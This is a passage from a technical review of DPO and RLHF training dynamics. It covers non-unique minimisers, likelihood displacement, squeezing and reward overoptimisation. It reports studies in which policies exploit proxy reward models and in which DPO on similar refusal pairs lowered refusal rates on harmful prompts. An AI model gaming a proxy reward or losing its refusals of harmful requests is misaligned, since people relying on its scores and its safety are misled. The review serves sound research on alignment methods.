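A unique minimiser requires both overlap and differences $d$ that span every direction in which the weights can change. If some change in the weights leaves $\theta \cdot d$ the same for every comparison, the loss is flat in that direction. Giving each response its own feature reduces the problem to the tournament case, where one flat direction is the harmless one of adding the same constant to every weight.

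Sharing parameters can make the solution unique without any comparisons that involve C. Suppose the only feature is the number of examples in a response, and that A has one, B has none and C has two. Three votes out of four for A over B imply a weight of $\log 3$ per example, so C must have a reward of $2\log 3$. The DPO solution is then unique, with probabilities of 0.353 for A, 0.118 for B and 0.529 for C. If C had no examples, its reward would equal B's, and the unique solution would be 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111. In both cases C's probability depends on the assumption that people value every example equally, so the unique solution is wrong if they find two examples tedious.

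A linear model with more weights than comparisons can separate the data completely, even if the labellers chose at random. If the differences $d$ are linearly independent, some choice of weights makes $\theta \cdot d = 1$ for every comparison. A language model is not linear, but its log-probabilities change almost linearly with small changes in the weights, so complete separation is also a risk when a large network has more weights than comparisons. Two conflicting labels on the same pair would prevent it, because their differences $d$ point in opposite directions, but few datasets collect repeated labels.

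### Hong and colleagues' argument against DPO

Hong and colleagues argue that DPO may not find the optimal RLHF policy. That policy is the only one whose implicit reward matches the true reward up to a constant, and DPO finds it if the DPO loss has a unique minimiser. But a response can be any sequence of tokens of any length, so each prompt has infinitely many possible responses, and a dataset contains only a few of them. The loss may therefore have many minimisers, only one of which is the RLHF optimum.

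The central step is their Proposition B.5. If there is a response $y^*$ that never appears in any pair, then whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, it has more than one. The proof turns any minimiser into another. Multiply the probability of every response except $y^*$ by the same factor $k$, between 0 and 1, and give the probability this frees to $y^*$:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) = k\,\hat{\pi}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for } y \neq y^*, \qquad \tilde{\pi}(y^* \mid x) = 1 - k\big(1 - \hat{\pi}(y^* \mid x)\big).$$

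The new probabilities are never negative and still add up to 1. Every implicit reward except that of $y^*$ falls by the same amount, $\beta \log(1/k)$, so the margins between them do not change. The loss depends only on those margins, so it does not change either. In the toy case, starting from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and taking $k = 0.5$ gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the policy in the third row of the earlier table.

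The proof assumes that the network can represent the new policy, which requires moving probability to one response while keeping all the other ratios the same. A real network usually cannot do this exactly. It could still make a broad class of unseen responses more probable while barely changing the margins in the data, which would be just as harmful.

Hong and colleagues write that uniqueness also fails when the graph of comparisons is not fully connected, or when every other response is compared only with one shared winner. If A beat B and A beat C, but nobody compared B with C, the data don't show which of B and C is better. This matters for popular datasets such as UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt with scores from GPT-4. A common version of it pairs the best of the four with just one other. Hong and colleagues add that DPO in effect fits a separate Bradley-Terry model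 for every prompt, so the uniqueness conditions would have to hold for each prompt.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are less conclusive than their mathematics. They had already found that when a response is taken from a different prompt, DPO gives it an implicit reward not much below that of an ordinary losing response. The toy case would explain this, since the loss leaves the reward of C undetermined there, and these mismatched responses likewise do not appear in DPO's training pairs. They then took 500 test prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four scored responses, and measured the correlation between implicit reward and score within each prompt. The average for DPO was 0.47, where a perfect linear match would give 1.

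Non-uniqueness is only one possible cause of that low figure. GPT-4's scores are a noisy substitute for the true reward, and even a correct Bradley-Terry reward need not increase linearly with them. The prompts also came from a test set, so the result depends on generalisation. A variant built on a model with a unique maximum-likelihood solution reached only 0.58 on the same test. Although that variant only approximates its ideal loss, its result suggests that most of the gap has other causes, or at least that this remedy leaves most of it in place (see "Which changes to DPO restore a unique solution, and do they help?").

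### Minimisers that nearly abandon the preferred responses

Hong and colleagues' proposition covers cases where a minimiser exists. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the one-sided case, where the loss approaches its lowest value only in a limit. They ignore the prompt, assume that no response appears in more than one pair, and give every response its own parameter. Under these assumptions, for every $\beta > 0$, the odds of each winner against its loser, measured relative to the reference policy, must go to infinity at any global minimiser.

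If the reference policy gives every response some probability, a policy is a global minimiser of the DPO loss exactly when the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero and every winner keeps a probability above zero. The second requirement is very weak. If there are three responses, A, B and C, and the only comparison prefers A to B, a minimiser can give A a probability of one in a million and C nearly all the rest. The minimisers therefore include policies that give all the preferred responses in the dataset almost no probability and put nearly all of it on text that nobody has judged.

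The set also includes sensible policies, such as one that moves all of B's probability to A. The proposition allows both kinds, so it can't be used to predict what training will do (see "How do probabilities move during DPO and RLHF training?"). It does show that a DPO loss close to zero is not evidence that the model has become more likely to write the preferred responses.

Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are closer to practice than they may seem, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. They describe the problem as a kind of overfitting, but whereas an ordinary overfitted model reproduces its training examples too faithfully, an overfitted DPO policy may almost never produce anything like the good responses it trained on. However, real responses share words and real networks share parameters. The seriousness of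 the problem depends on how much this parameter sharing restrains the network, which cannot be settled by a proof that gives each response its own parameter.

### How much data would make the solution unique?

More labels on the same pairs would make the data less one-sided. If people prefer A to B with a probability of 3/4, a single label is always one-sided, and one time in four it favours B. The DPO loss on that pair then approaches zero as the model's probability of A approaches zero, although most people prefer A. The chance that all the labels agree is still 32% with four labels per pair, but falls to about 6% with ten.

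Uniqueness also requires comparisons that link every response. Suppose people's choices follow Bradley-Terry with finite rewards, the sampler draws pairs that link all responses, and the number of labels is unlimited. Every preference probability is then strictly between 0 and 1, and the average loss on each pair is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. The true reward achieves this for all pairs at once, so any minimiser must have the correct reward margin on every pair the sampler can draw. Adding these margins along chains of pairs gives the correct margin between any two responses, so the policy is unique.

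Rafailov and colleagues' equivalence holds in this setting. Hong and colleagues present the DPO result as showing that the maximum-likelihood estimate yields the RLHF optimum *if* that estimate is unique. So the two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about whether it is reasonable to assume uniqueness.

Hong and colleagues go too far when they argue that the proposition refutes a popular claim that DPO will work better given enough data. Their argument holds if "enough data" means unlimited labels on a fixed set of responses, or unlimited pairs from a sampler that can never produce some responses. But a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token sequence a nonzero probability, so in the limit its pairs cover all responses and the proposition no longer applies.

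No real dataset comes close to that limit. Even short responses have so many possible wordings that any dataset people could collect will omit almost all of them. For a typical prompt, the comparison graph has a single arrow between two nodes, and every other node is isolated. Most prompts users will type do not appear in the data at all. Considered separately for each prompt, the DPO solution is therefore essentially never unique, and any good behaviour outside the training pairs must come from how the network generalises.

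Extra data can be useful without making the solution unique. Comparisons on many prompts constrain the shared weights, and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how extreme the margins can become. More varied responses also leave fewer regions where the data doesn't constrain the policy. The section "Does it matter which model wrote the responses being compared?" discusses how much coverage a method needs to guarantee a good policy.

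### The reward model has the same defect

In a summary for general readers, Hong and colleagues write that Bradley-Terry performs adequately for training reward models in general, and that the theoretical flaw lies in using it for DPO's implicit rewards. The toy case does not support such a sharp distinction. If people compare only A and B, and choose A three times out of four, the reward-model loss is minimized when A's reward is $\log 3$ above B's. Even with B's reward fixed at 0, C's reward can be any number without changing the loss. The policy produced by the second stage of RLHF then depends on that arbitrary number.

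| Fitted rewards of A, B, C | Reward-model loss | RLHF policy for $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10, 0, −5 | 0.562 | 0.749, 0.250, 0.001 |
| 1.10, 0, 0 | 0.562 | 0.667, 0.222, 0.111 |
| 1.10, 0, 2.48 | 0.562 | 0.300, 0.100, 0.600 |
| 1.10, 0, 5 | 0.562 | 0.038, 0.013, 0.949 |

In each row, A is three times as probable as B, and C gets the rest. Every finite reward for C gives an RLHF optimum that also minimises the DPO loss, and every DPO minimiser that gives all three responses some probability is the RLHF optimum for some reward for C. If neither model is limited in what it can represent, the two methods therefore have the same ambiguity.

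One-sided data also affect both methods. If response A always beats response B, the reward-model loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite reward model minimises it. Without regularisation, the gap depends on when training stops.

One defence of reward models is that they have an easier task. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any monotonic transformation of the true reward is enough. This argument works for methods such as best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It only partly applies to the second stage of RLHF, where the size of the reward gaps determines how far the policy moves.

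Even if only the ranking mattered, the comparisons would not determine C's place in it. Its reward could be 5, which puts it above A, or −5, which puts it below B, and the comparisons fit both equally well. However, Sun proves a convergence rate for Bradley-Terry reward models that use embeddings, the numerical representations of text inside a language model. This is possible because these models can use comparisons of some responses to estimate the rewards of others. A DPO policy also shares information between responses, so both methods can generalise, though not necessarily to the same degree.

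### What still distinguishes RLHF

RLHF has two stages, and only the first lacks a unique solution. Once the reward model assigns a finite score to every response, including C, the penalised objective has exactly one best policy. Suppose A won every comparison and training stopped when the reward model's scores for A, B and C were 3, −3 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is (0.973, 0.002, 0.024). With $\beta = 10$, it is (0.521, 0.286, 0.193), which is much closer to the reference. The KL penalty applies to every possible response, including those that were never compared.

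Fisch and colleagues also argue for explicit reward models. A reward model with finite outputs predicts a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every pair, so training a policy to match it doesn't push the probability of any response to zero. Developers can also regularise the reward model directly. Part of this advantage comes from stopping reward-model training early, since the unregularised likelihood would otherwise push the outputs towards infinity too. A DPO run that stops early also has finite implicit rewards. But RLHF can then train the policy to its optimum without widening the reward gaps, whereas every further step towards the minimum of the DPO loss widens them.

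Unlike DPO, PPO also samples responses during training. If the reward model scores C too highly, the policy will move towards C, but developers can read the responses it produces and ask people to compare them with A. With DPO, a rise in C's probability may go unnoticed until someone tests the finished model.

This difference would remain even if the true reward were known. Fisch and colleagues prove that training a policy's implicit reward to match known reward differences on a fixed set of response pairs recovers the RLHF optimum, but their theorem assumes that the pairs cover all possible responses. PPO doesn't need a fixed set of pairs because it scores responses sampled from the current policy. It can still miss good responses that the policy almost never samples.

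RLHF therefore has a better way of using a score for C, but it has no more information than DPO about whether people would like C. RLHF's score depends on how the reward model generalises, while DPO's implicit reward for C depends on how the policy generalises. Either may be wrong, and which is more reliable has to be tested empirically because it can't be determined from the likelihood (see "When does a separate reward model help or hurt?").

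## How do probabilities move during DPO and RLHF training?

DPO training makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, but both often become less probable. The probability they lose goes to responses outside the data, which may be harmless rewordings of the preferred response or may mean the opposite. RLHF updates the policy on responses it has just generated, so the reward model scores any new kind of text that begins to appear. Training can still go wrong if those scores are wrong, and it is slow if they are nearly equal.

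### The DPO gradient

For one pair, let $m = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$ be the margin between the implicit rewards, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy is fixed and drops out when one differentiates the margin, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

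The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weighting already described. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training and larger for pairs in the wrong order. It never reaches zero, so training on a pair with a single label keeps widening the margin.

The DPO gradient controls only the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss can therefore decrease even as the preferred response becomes less probable, if the rejected response's log-probability falls faster.

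### Which minimiser does gradient descent reach?

In the earlier case where people chose A over B three times out of four and never saw C, any probability for C gives the same minimal loss, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes. If each response has its own logit (a number that the softmax function exponentiates and normalises to produce a probability), the normaliser cancels in $\log\pi(A) - \log\pi(B)$. Each gradient step therefore raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged.

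Starting from the reference policy with $\beta = 1$, training converges when the gap between A and B reaches $\log 3$. A's logit has then risen by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 3$ and B's has fallen by as much. This multiplies A's weight by $\sqrt 3$ and divides B's by $\sqrt 3$:

$$0.4\sqrt{3} \approx 0.693, \qquad 0.4/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.231, \qquad 0.2.$$

Dividing by their sum, 1.124, gives probabilities of 0.617, 0.206 and 0.178. C loses a little probability only because the sum has grown.

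This is a sensible policy, but the starting point and the parameterisation determine the probability it gives C. RLHF would produce the same policy from a reward model that scored C halfway between A and B. A reward model with one free score per response, trained from zero, would score C this way, so the two methods still agree. The minimiser closest to the reference in KL divergence is slightly different and gives C a probability of 0.222.

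If A won every comparison, the logits of A and B would move apart forever and the probability of answering A would approach 1. Fisch and colleagues describe policies that minimise the DPO loss but almost never produce the winner. Such policies still exist in this case, but gradient descent from the reference policy does not approach them. With one pair and independent logits, the winner's probability rises at every step.

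An early analysis seemed to find a bias in the DPO loss itself. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) differentiate the loss in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* with respect to two ratios, $x_1 = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ for the winning response and $x_2 = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$ for the losing one. The magnitude of the derivative for the winner is $x_2/x_1$ times that for the loser, and this factor is below 1 once training has made $x_1$ larger than $x_2$. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of losing responses faster than it raises that of winning ones.

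That conclusion does not follow, because training adjusts the network's weights rather than the two ratios directly. With independent logits, A's ratio rises by 0.54 and B's falls by 0.49, the reverse of the predicted order. The analysis also cannot explain why a winner would lose probability, because its gradient always pushes $x_1$ upwards. Explaining that requires looking at how responses share parameters.

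### Why shared parameters change the outcome

Let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the network's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the log-probability of any response $y$ to the same prompt by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; g_y \cdot (g_w - g_l).$$

The gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The winner's own log-probability changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$, which is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is sufficiently longer. In that case, the part of the update that lowers the loser's log-probability reduces the winner's by more than the other part raises it.

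*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves related results for a broad class of losses that includes DPO. At a well-behaved local minimum, adding a comparison with a very small weight cannot reduce the winner's margin over the loser. The guarantee does not extend in general to the winner's own score or probability, although it does for a version of Bradley-Terry with a separate score for each response. The margin result requires a strict minimum, which ordinary preference data may not provide.

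Bareilles and colleagues also trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and recorded how each gradient step changed the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Some steps lowered the chosen response's score or raised the rejected one's.

A model with a single parameter is enough to produce the effect. Suppose A is "No", B is "Never" and C is "Yes", and the model can only adjust how much it favours negative answers. On this scale, "No" scores 1, "Never" 2 and "Yes" −1. If people prefer "No" to "Never" three times out of four, the model can fit those preferences only by favouring negative answers less. The probability of "No" then falls from 0.4 to 0.171, while "Never" ends at 0.057 and "Yes" at 0.771. The loss reaches the same minimum as before, 0.562.

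This solution is unique, so likelihood displacement does not require more than one minimiser. RLHF would reach the same policy if its reward model were limited to the same feature.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores order. They prove that when such a model starts from uniform probabilities, DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the probability of the preferred response. Probability moves towards a sequence that repeats the word most over-represented in the preferred response.

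For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of "very", "good", "bad" and "answer", and is trained on one pair in which "very good answer" was preferred to "very bad answer". The responses differ only in "good" and "bad", so training raises the logit of "good", lowers the logit of "bad" and doesn't change the logits of "very" and "answer".

| Rise in the logit of "good" | DPO loss ($\beta = 1$) | Probability of "very good answer" | Probability of "good good good" |
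|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.69 | 0.223 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.747 |

The preferred response's probability rises at first and then falls almost to zero. Stopping training at the second row would avoid the worst of this, but Fisch and colleagues point out that pairs of similar responses deteriorate sooner than pairs of distinct ones, so no single stopping time suits a dataset that contains both. A real language model uses context, so it need not repeat one word like this, but its responses also share words and parameters.

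### Likelihood displacement in language models

Several groups noticed that preferred responses lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) later named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though the loss has improved. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

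Earlier explanations relied on limited model capacity, long responses or large numbers of training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times per setting. The table gives the largest average fall in probability during training for some of the answer pairs.

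| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" with a leading space |

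The size of a fall in probability is a poor measure of the harm it does. The largest fall, in the last row, did the least harm because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer.

Razin and colleagues explain these results through the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. A language model chooses the next token by comparing its internal state with each token's vector. DPO moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of the negative meaning the two vectors share, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

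For longer responses, similarity also depends on the hidden embeddings, the internal states from which the model predicts each token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these embeddings over the winner and the loser. Razin and colleagues define the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients above, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of preferred responses. The prediction was tested by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and training models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in every model. Training on the lowest-scoring subsets made preferred responses more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict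 the falls.

The most worrying experiment involved training models to refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train, and used a judge model to mark refusals as preferable. The starting models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and another reward model decided which was better. Training with DPO then lowered the share of the training prompts that the models refused:

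| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. As with "No" and "Never", the model learned to avoid one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and some of the probability went to compliance. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers caused the same drop. The result doesn't mean that DPO makes models less safe in general, since most of these pairs contained little information about whether to refuse.

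### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another reason for the fall, which comes from the softmax function. When a gradient step lowers a token's log-probability, it lowers that token's logit and raises the logits of all other tokens, each in proportion to its own current probability. The most probable of these other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. The paper calls this the *squeezing effect*.

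Suppose that the model is choosing between four tokens, and training takes one step of size 1 to make one of them less probable.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After a step against token 4 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After a step against token 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Token 4 started with a probability of only 0.01, so almost all of the 0.10 that token 1 gains comes from tokens 2 and 3. A step that lowers the probability of the model's most likely token instead spreads probability over the other tokens. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model was already unlikely to write the losing response, which is common when another model or a person wrote it.

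DPO also pushes the winner up. When both answers to a prompt are one token long, this exactly cancels the boost to the other logits, which is why C's logit stayed still in the earlier example. In longer responses, the winner and the loser soon diverge, so the model predicts their later tokens from different preceding text and the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect only for a simple classifier with a negative gradient alone, so we need experiments to tell whether it matters for language models.

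They tested it on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training pairs from each of two datasets. During training they tracked the probabilities of the winners, the losers and other responses, including paraphrases that never appeared in training. Almost all of these became less probable during DPO. Paraphrases of the loser fell faster than paraphrases of the winner, as one would expect if training on a response also affects similar ones.

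Ren and Sutherland looked for where the probability had gone by taking the model's most probable token at each position in the winning response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the winning responses from −130 to −90. Each of the most probable tokens is predicted from the winner's actual preceding text, so together they may not form a sentence the model would write, but their rise shows that the distribution became much more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

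*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the same squeezing effect to negative gradients that rapidly enlarge errors in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

### When displacement does not occur, or does no harm

A fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses can be unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that starts from the identity

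$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

If supervised fine-tuning has made the reference policy match the distribution of preferred responses exactly, the left-hand side is the average change in the log-probability of those responses. Any change to the policy must then lower their average log-probability, even if it improves the policy. But the match is never exact in practice, and Razin and colleagues found datasets on which preferred responses gained probability, so a DPO run need not make them less likely.

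In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by training only on pairs whose two responses were more distinct, keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. They also trained on human-labelled responses from a range of models, and the preferred responses became more probable. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did (see "Which changes to DPO restore a unique solution, and do they help?").

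Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned the model on both winners and losers before DPO, so that the losers would no longer be improbable when DPO began lowering their probability. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned on winners alone, as judged by ChatGPT. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

Sampling the pairs from the current policy should also weaken squeezing, because the losing responses are then ones the model is likely to write (see "Does it matter which model wrote the responses being compared?"). But displacement can still occur, as it did in the refusal experiment, where the pairs were sampled from the starting model but the two responses were too similar to prevent it.

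Displacement may usually be harmless in ordinary instruction following. Razin and colleagues note that DPO and its relatives have improved many models despite it. When a question has thousands of good answers, the probability can shift to many other acceptable ones, whereas the clear alternative to a refusal is a dangerous answer.

### How RLHF moves probabilities

In RLHF, the size of an update depends on how often the policy writes a response and on how its score compares with the average. Give each response its own logit again, and let $u(y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ be its reward minus the penalty. The gradient of the RLHF objective with respect to the logit of $y$ is

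$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(u(y) - \bar{u}\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is the policy's average of $u$. Updates stop when every response has the same $u$, which is the condition for the optimal policy.

At the start of training the penalty is zero. If the reward model scores A at 1 and B and C at 0, the logit gradients are 0.24 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.08 for C. In DPO, C's gradient was zero.

RLHF can also make preferred responses less probable. If the reward model wrongly scored C at 5, the gradients would be −0.16 for A, −0.56 for B and 0.72 for C. As the policy shifted, C would become more common among the samples. Its KL penalty would also grow and slow the shift, but only a better reward model would correct the error.

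The softmax mechanism behind squeezing also applies to reinforcement learning, which pushes down the probability of responses with below-average scores. Those responses come from the current policy, so it was usually fairly likely to generate them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on new responses at every iteration. It defines a score for identifying harmful token updates in advance.

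A more specific weakness of RLHF is that it learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's usual responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the scores differ using the *reward variance*, which is their variance over responses sampled from the policy. With scores of 1, 0 and 0 in the toy case, the variance is 0.24. With scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, the ranking is the same, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller and the initial gradients are 100 times smaller.

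Rescaling the scores would fix that example, but not every case. If the reward model also gives gibberish a score of −1, its scores span a wide range. But the policy never writes gibberish, so the scores of its actual responses remain almost equal.

Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that, with other factors held fixed, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The result assumes exact gradients and small steps, but real training estimates gradients from samples.

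They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model may rank only a fraction $2/N$ of pairs correctly, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. Any one response appears in that same fraction of pairs, so the model could rank one good response correctly against all the others and misrank every other pair. The proof assumes a separate logit for each response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between reward variance and training speed. In some experiments, a proxy reward model worked better than the true reward because its scores varied more.

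A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, because the variance of its rewards depends on the responses each policy generates. Accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses does not measure this variance.

DPO has no equivalent slowdown at the start of training, because every pair begins with a weight of $\beta/2$, however much better the winner was. This helps when small differences matter, but it also gives a pair of nearly identical refusals the same initial weight as a refusal paired with a harmful answer. A reward model would probably score the two refusals almost alike, so RLHF would barely distinguish between them.

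### Overoptimisation

With both methods, the training objective can keep improving after the responses have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting new human judgements at every step, they used a fixed reward model as the "gold standard". They labelled pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

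At first, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell while the proxy score kept rising. The curves varied smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping training early.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found consistent overoptimisation across different KL budgets. Like a separate reward model, DPO's implicit reward is an imperfect estimate from limited data, and training can move the policy too far towards responses that this reward scores highly.

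More recent measurements relate the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The divergence limits how strongly a policy can favour good responses, which gives the $\sqrt K$. The comparisons limit how many responses anyone has judged. With $M$ pairs, that is at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

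To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. They optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which reweights the reference policy towards high-scoring responses. They did not test DPO, so the experiments cannot show whether it overoptimises sooner than RLHF. The theoretical upper limit still applies to any policy chosen using the comparisons, with or without a reward model.

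Extra data has diminishing returns because of the logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so by this formula the policy can usefully move about twice as far from the reference in KL divergence, but the achievable gain rises by only about 40%.

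## Which changes to DPO restore a unique solution, and do they help?

Some changes to DPO give it a unique solution in simple cases, and some improve benchmark scores, but experiments have not shown that uniqueness causes the improvement. DPO has two defects. First, when one response is always preferred to another, the loss pushes the margin between them towards infinity. Second, the comparisons don't determine the probability of responses that were never compared. Label smoothing and IPO fix only the first defect. An added supervised loss and Hong and colleagues' energy-based loss mainly address the second. A penalty covering every response the reference policy can produce fixes both in theory, but has had little effect in experiments so far.

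### Keeping the margin finite

Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For a pair with margin $m$, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. If A beat B once, the reference policy gives them equal probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the best policy makes A nine times as probable as B. In the comparison graph, smoothing adds an arrow back for every arrow, so Ford's condition holds within any group of responses that comparisons connect.

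Label smoothing introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. If people choose A over B three times out of four, smoothing turns 75% into 70%, and the margin settles at 0.85 instead of 1.10. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers instead caps the predicted probability at 95%, but if every recorded choice favours the same response, the best fit is still an infinite margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that RLHF relies on two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each response, and it trusts the reward model on responses outside its training data. DPO avoids only the second. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed sampler $\mu$, minus a KL penalty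 with weight $\tau$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]\Big).$$

This is the RLHF formula with a win rate in place of the reward. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so even a response that always wins has a finite target. For a dataset of pairs, the loss is the average of

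$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

which rises again if the policy overshoots the target.

The next table shows the target margin in implicit reward, and the resulting odds of A against B when $\beta$ (or $\tau$) is 0.1.

| Loss | Margin if A always wins | Odds | Margin if A wins 3 in 4 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
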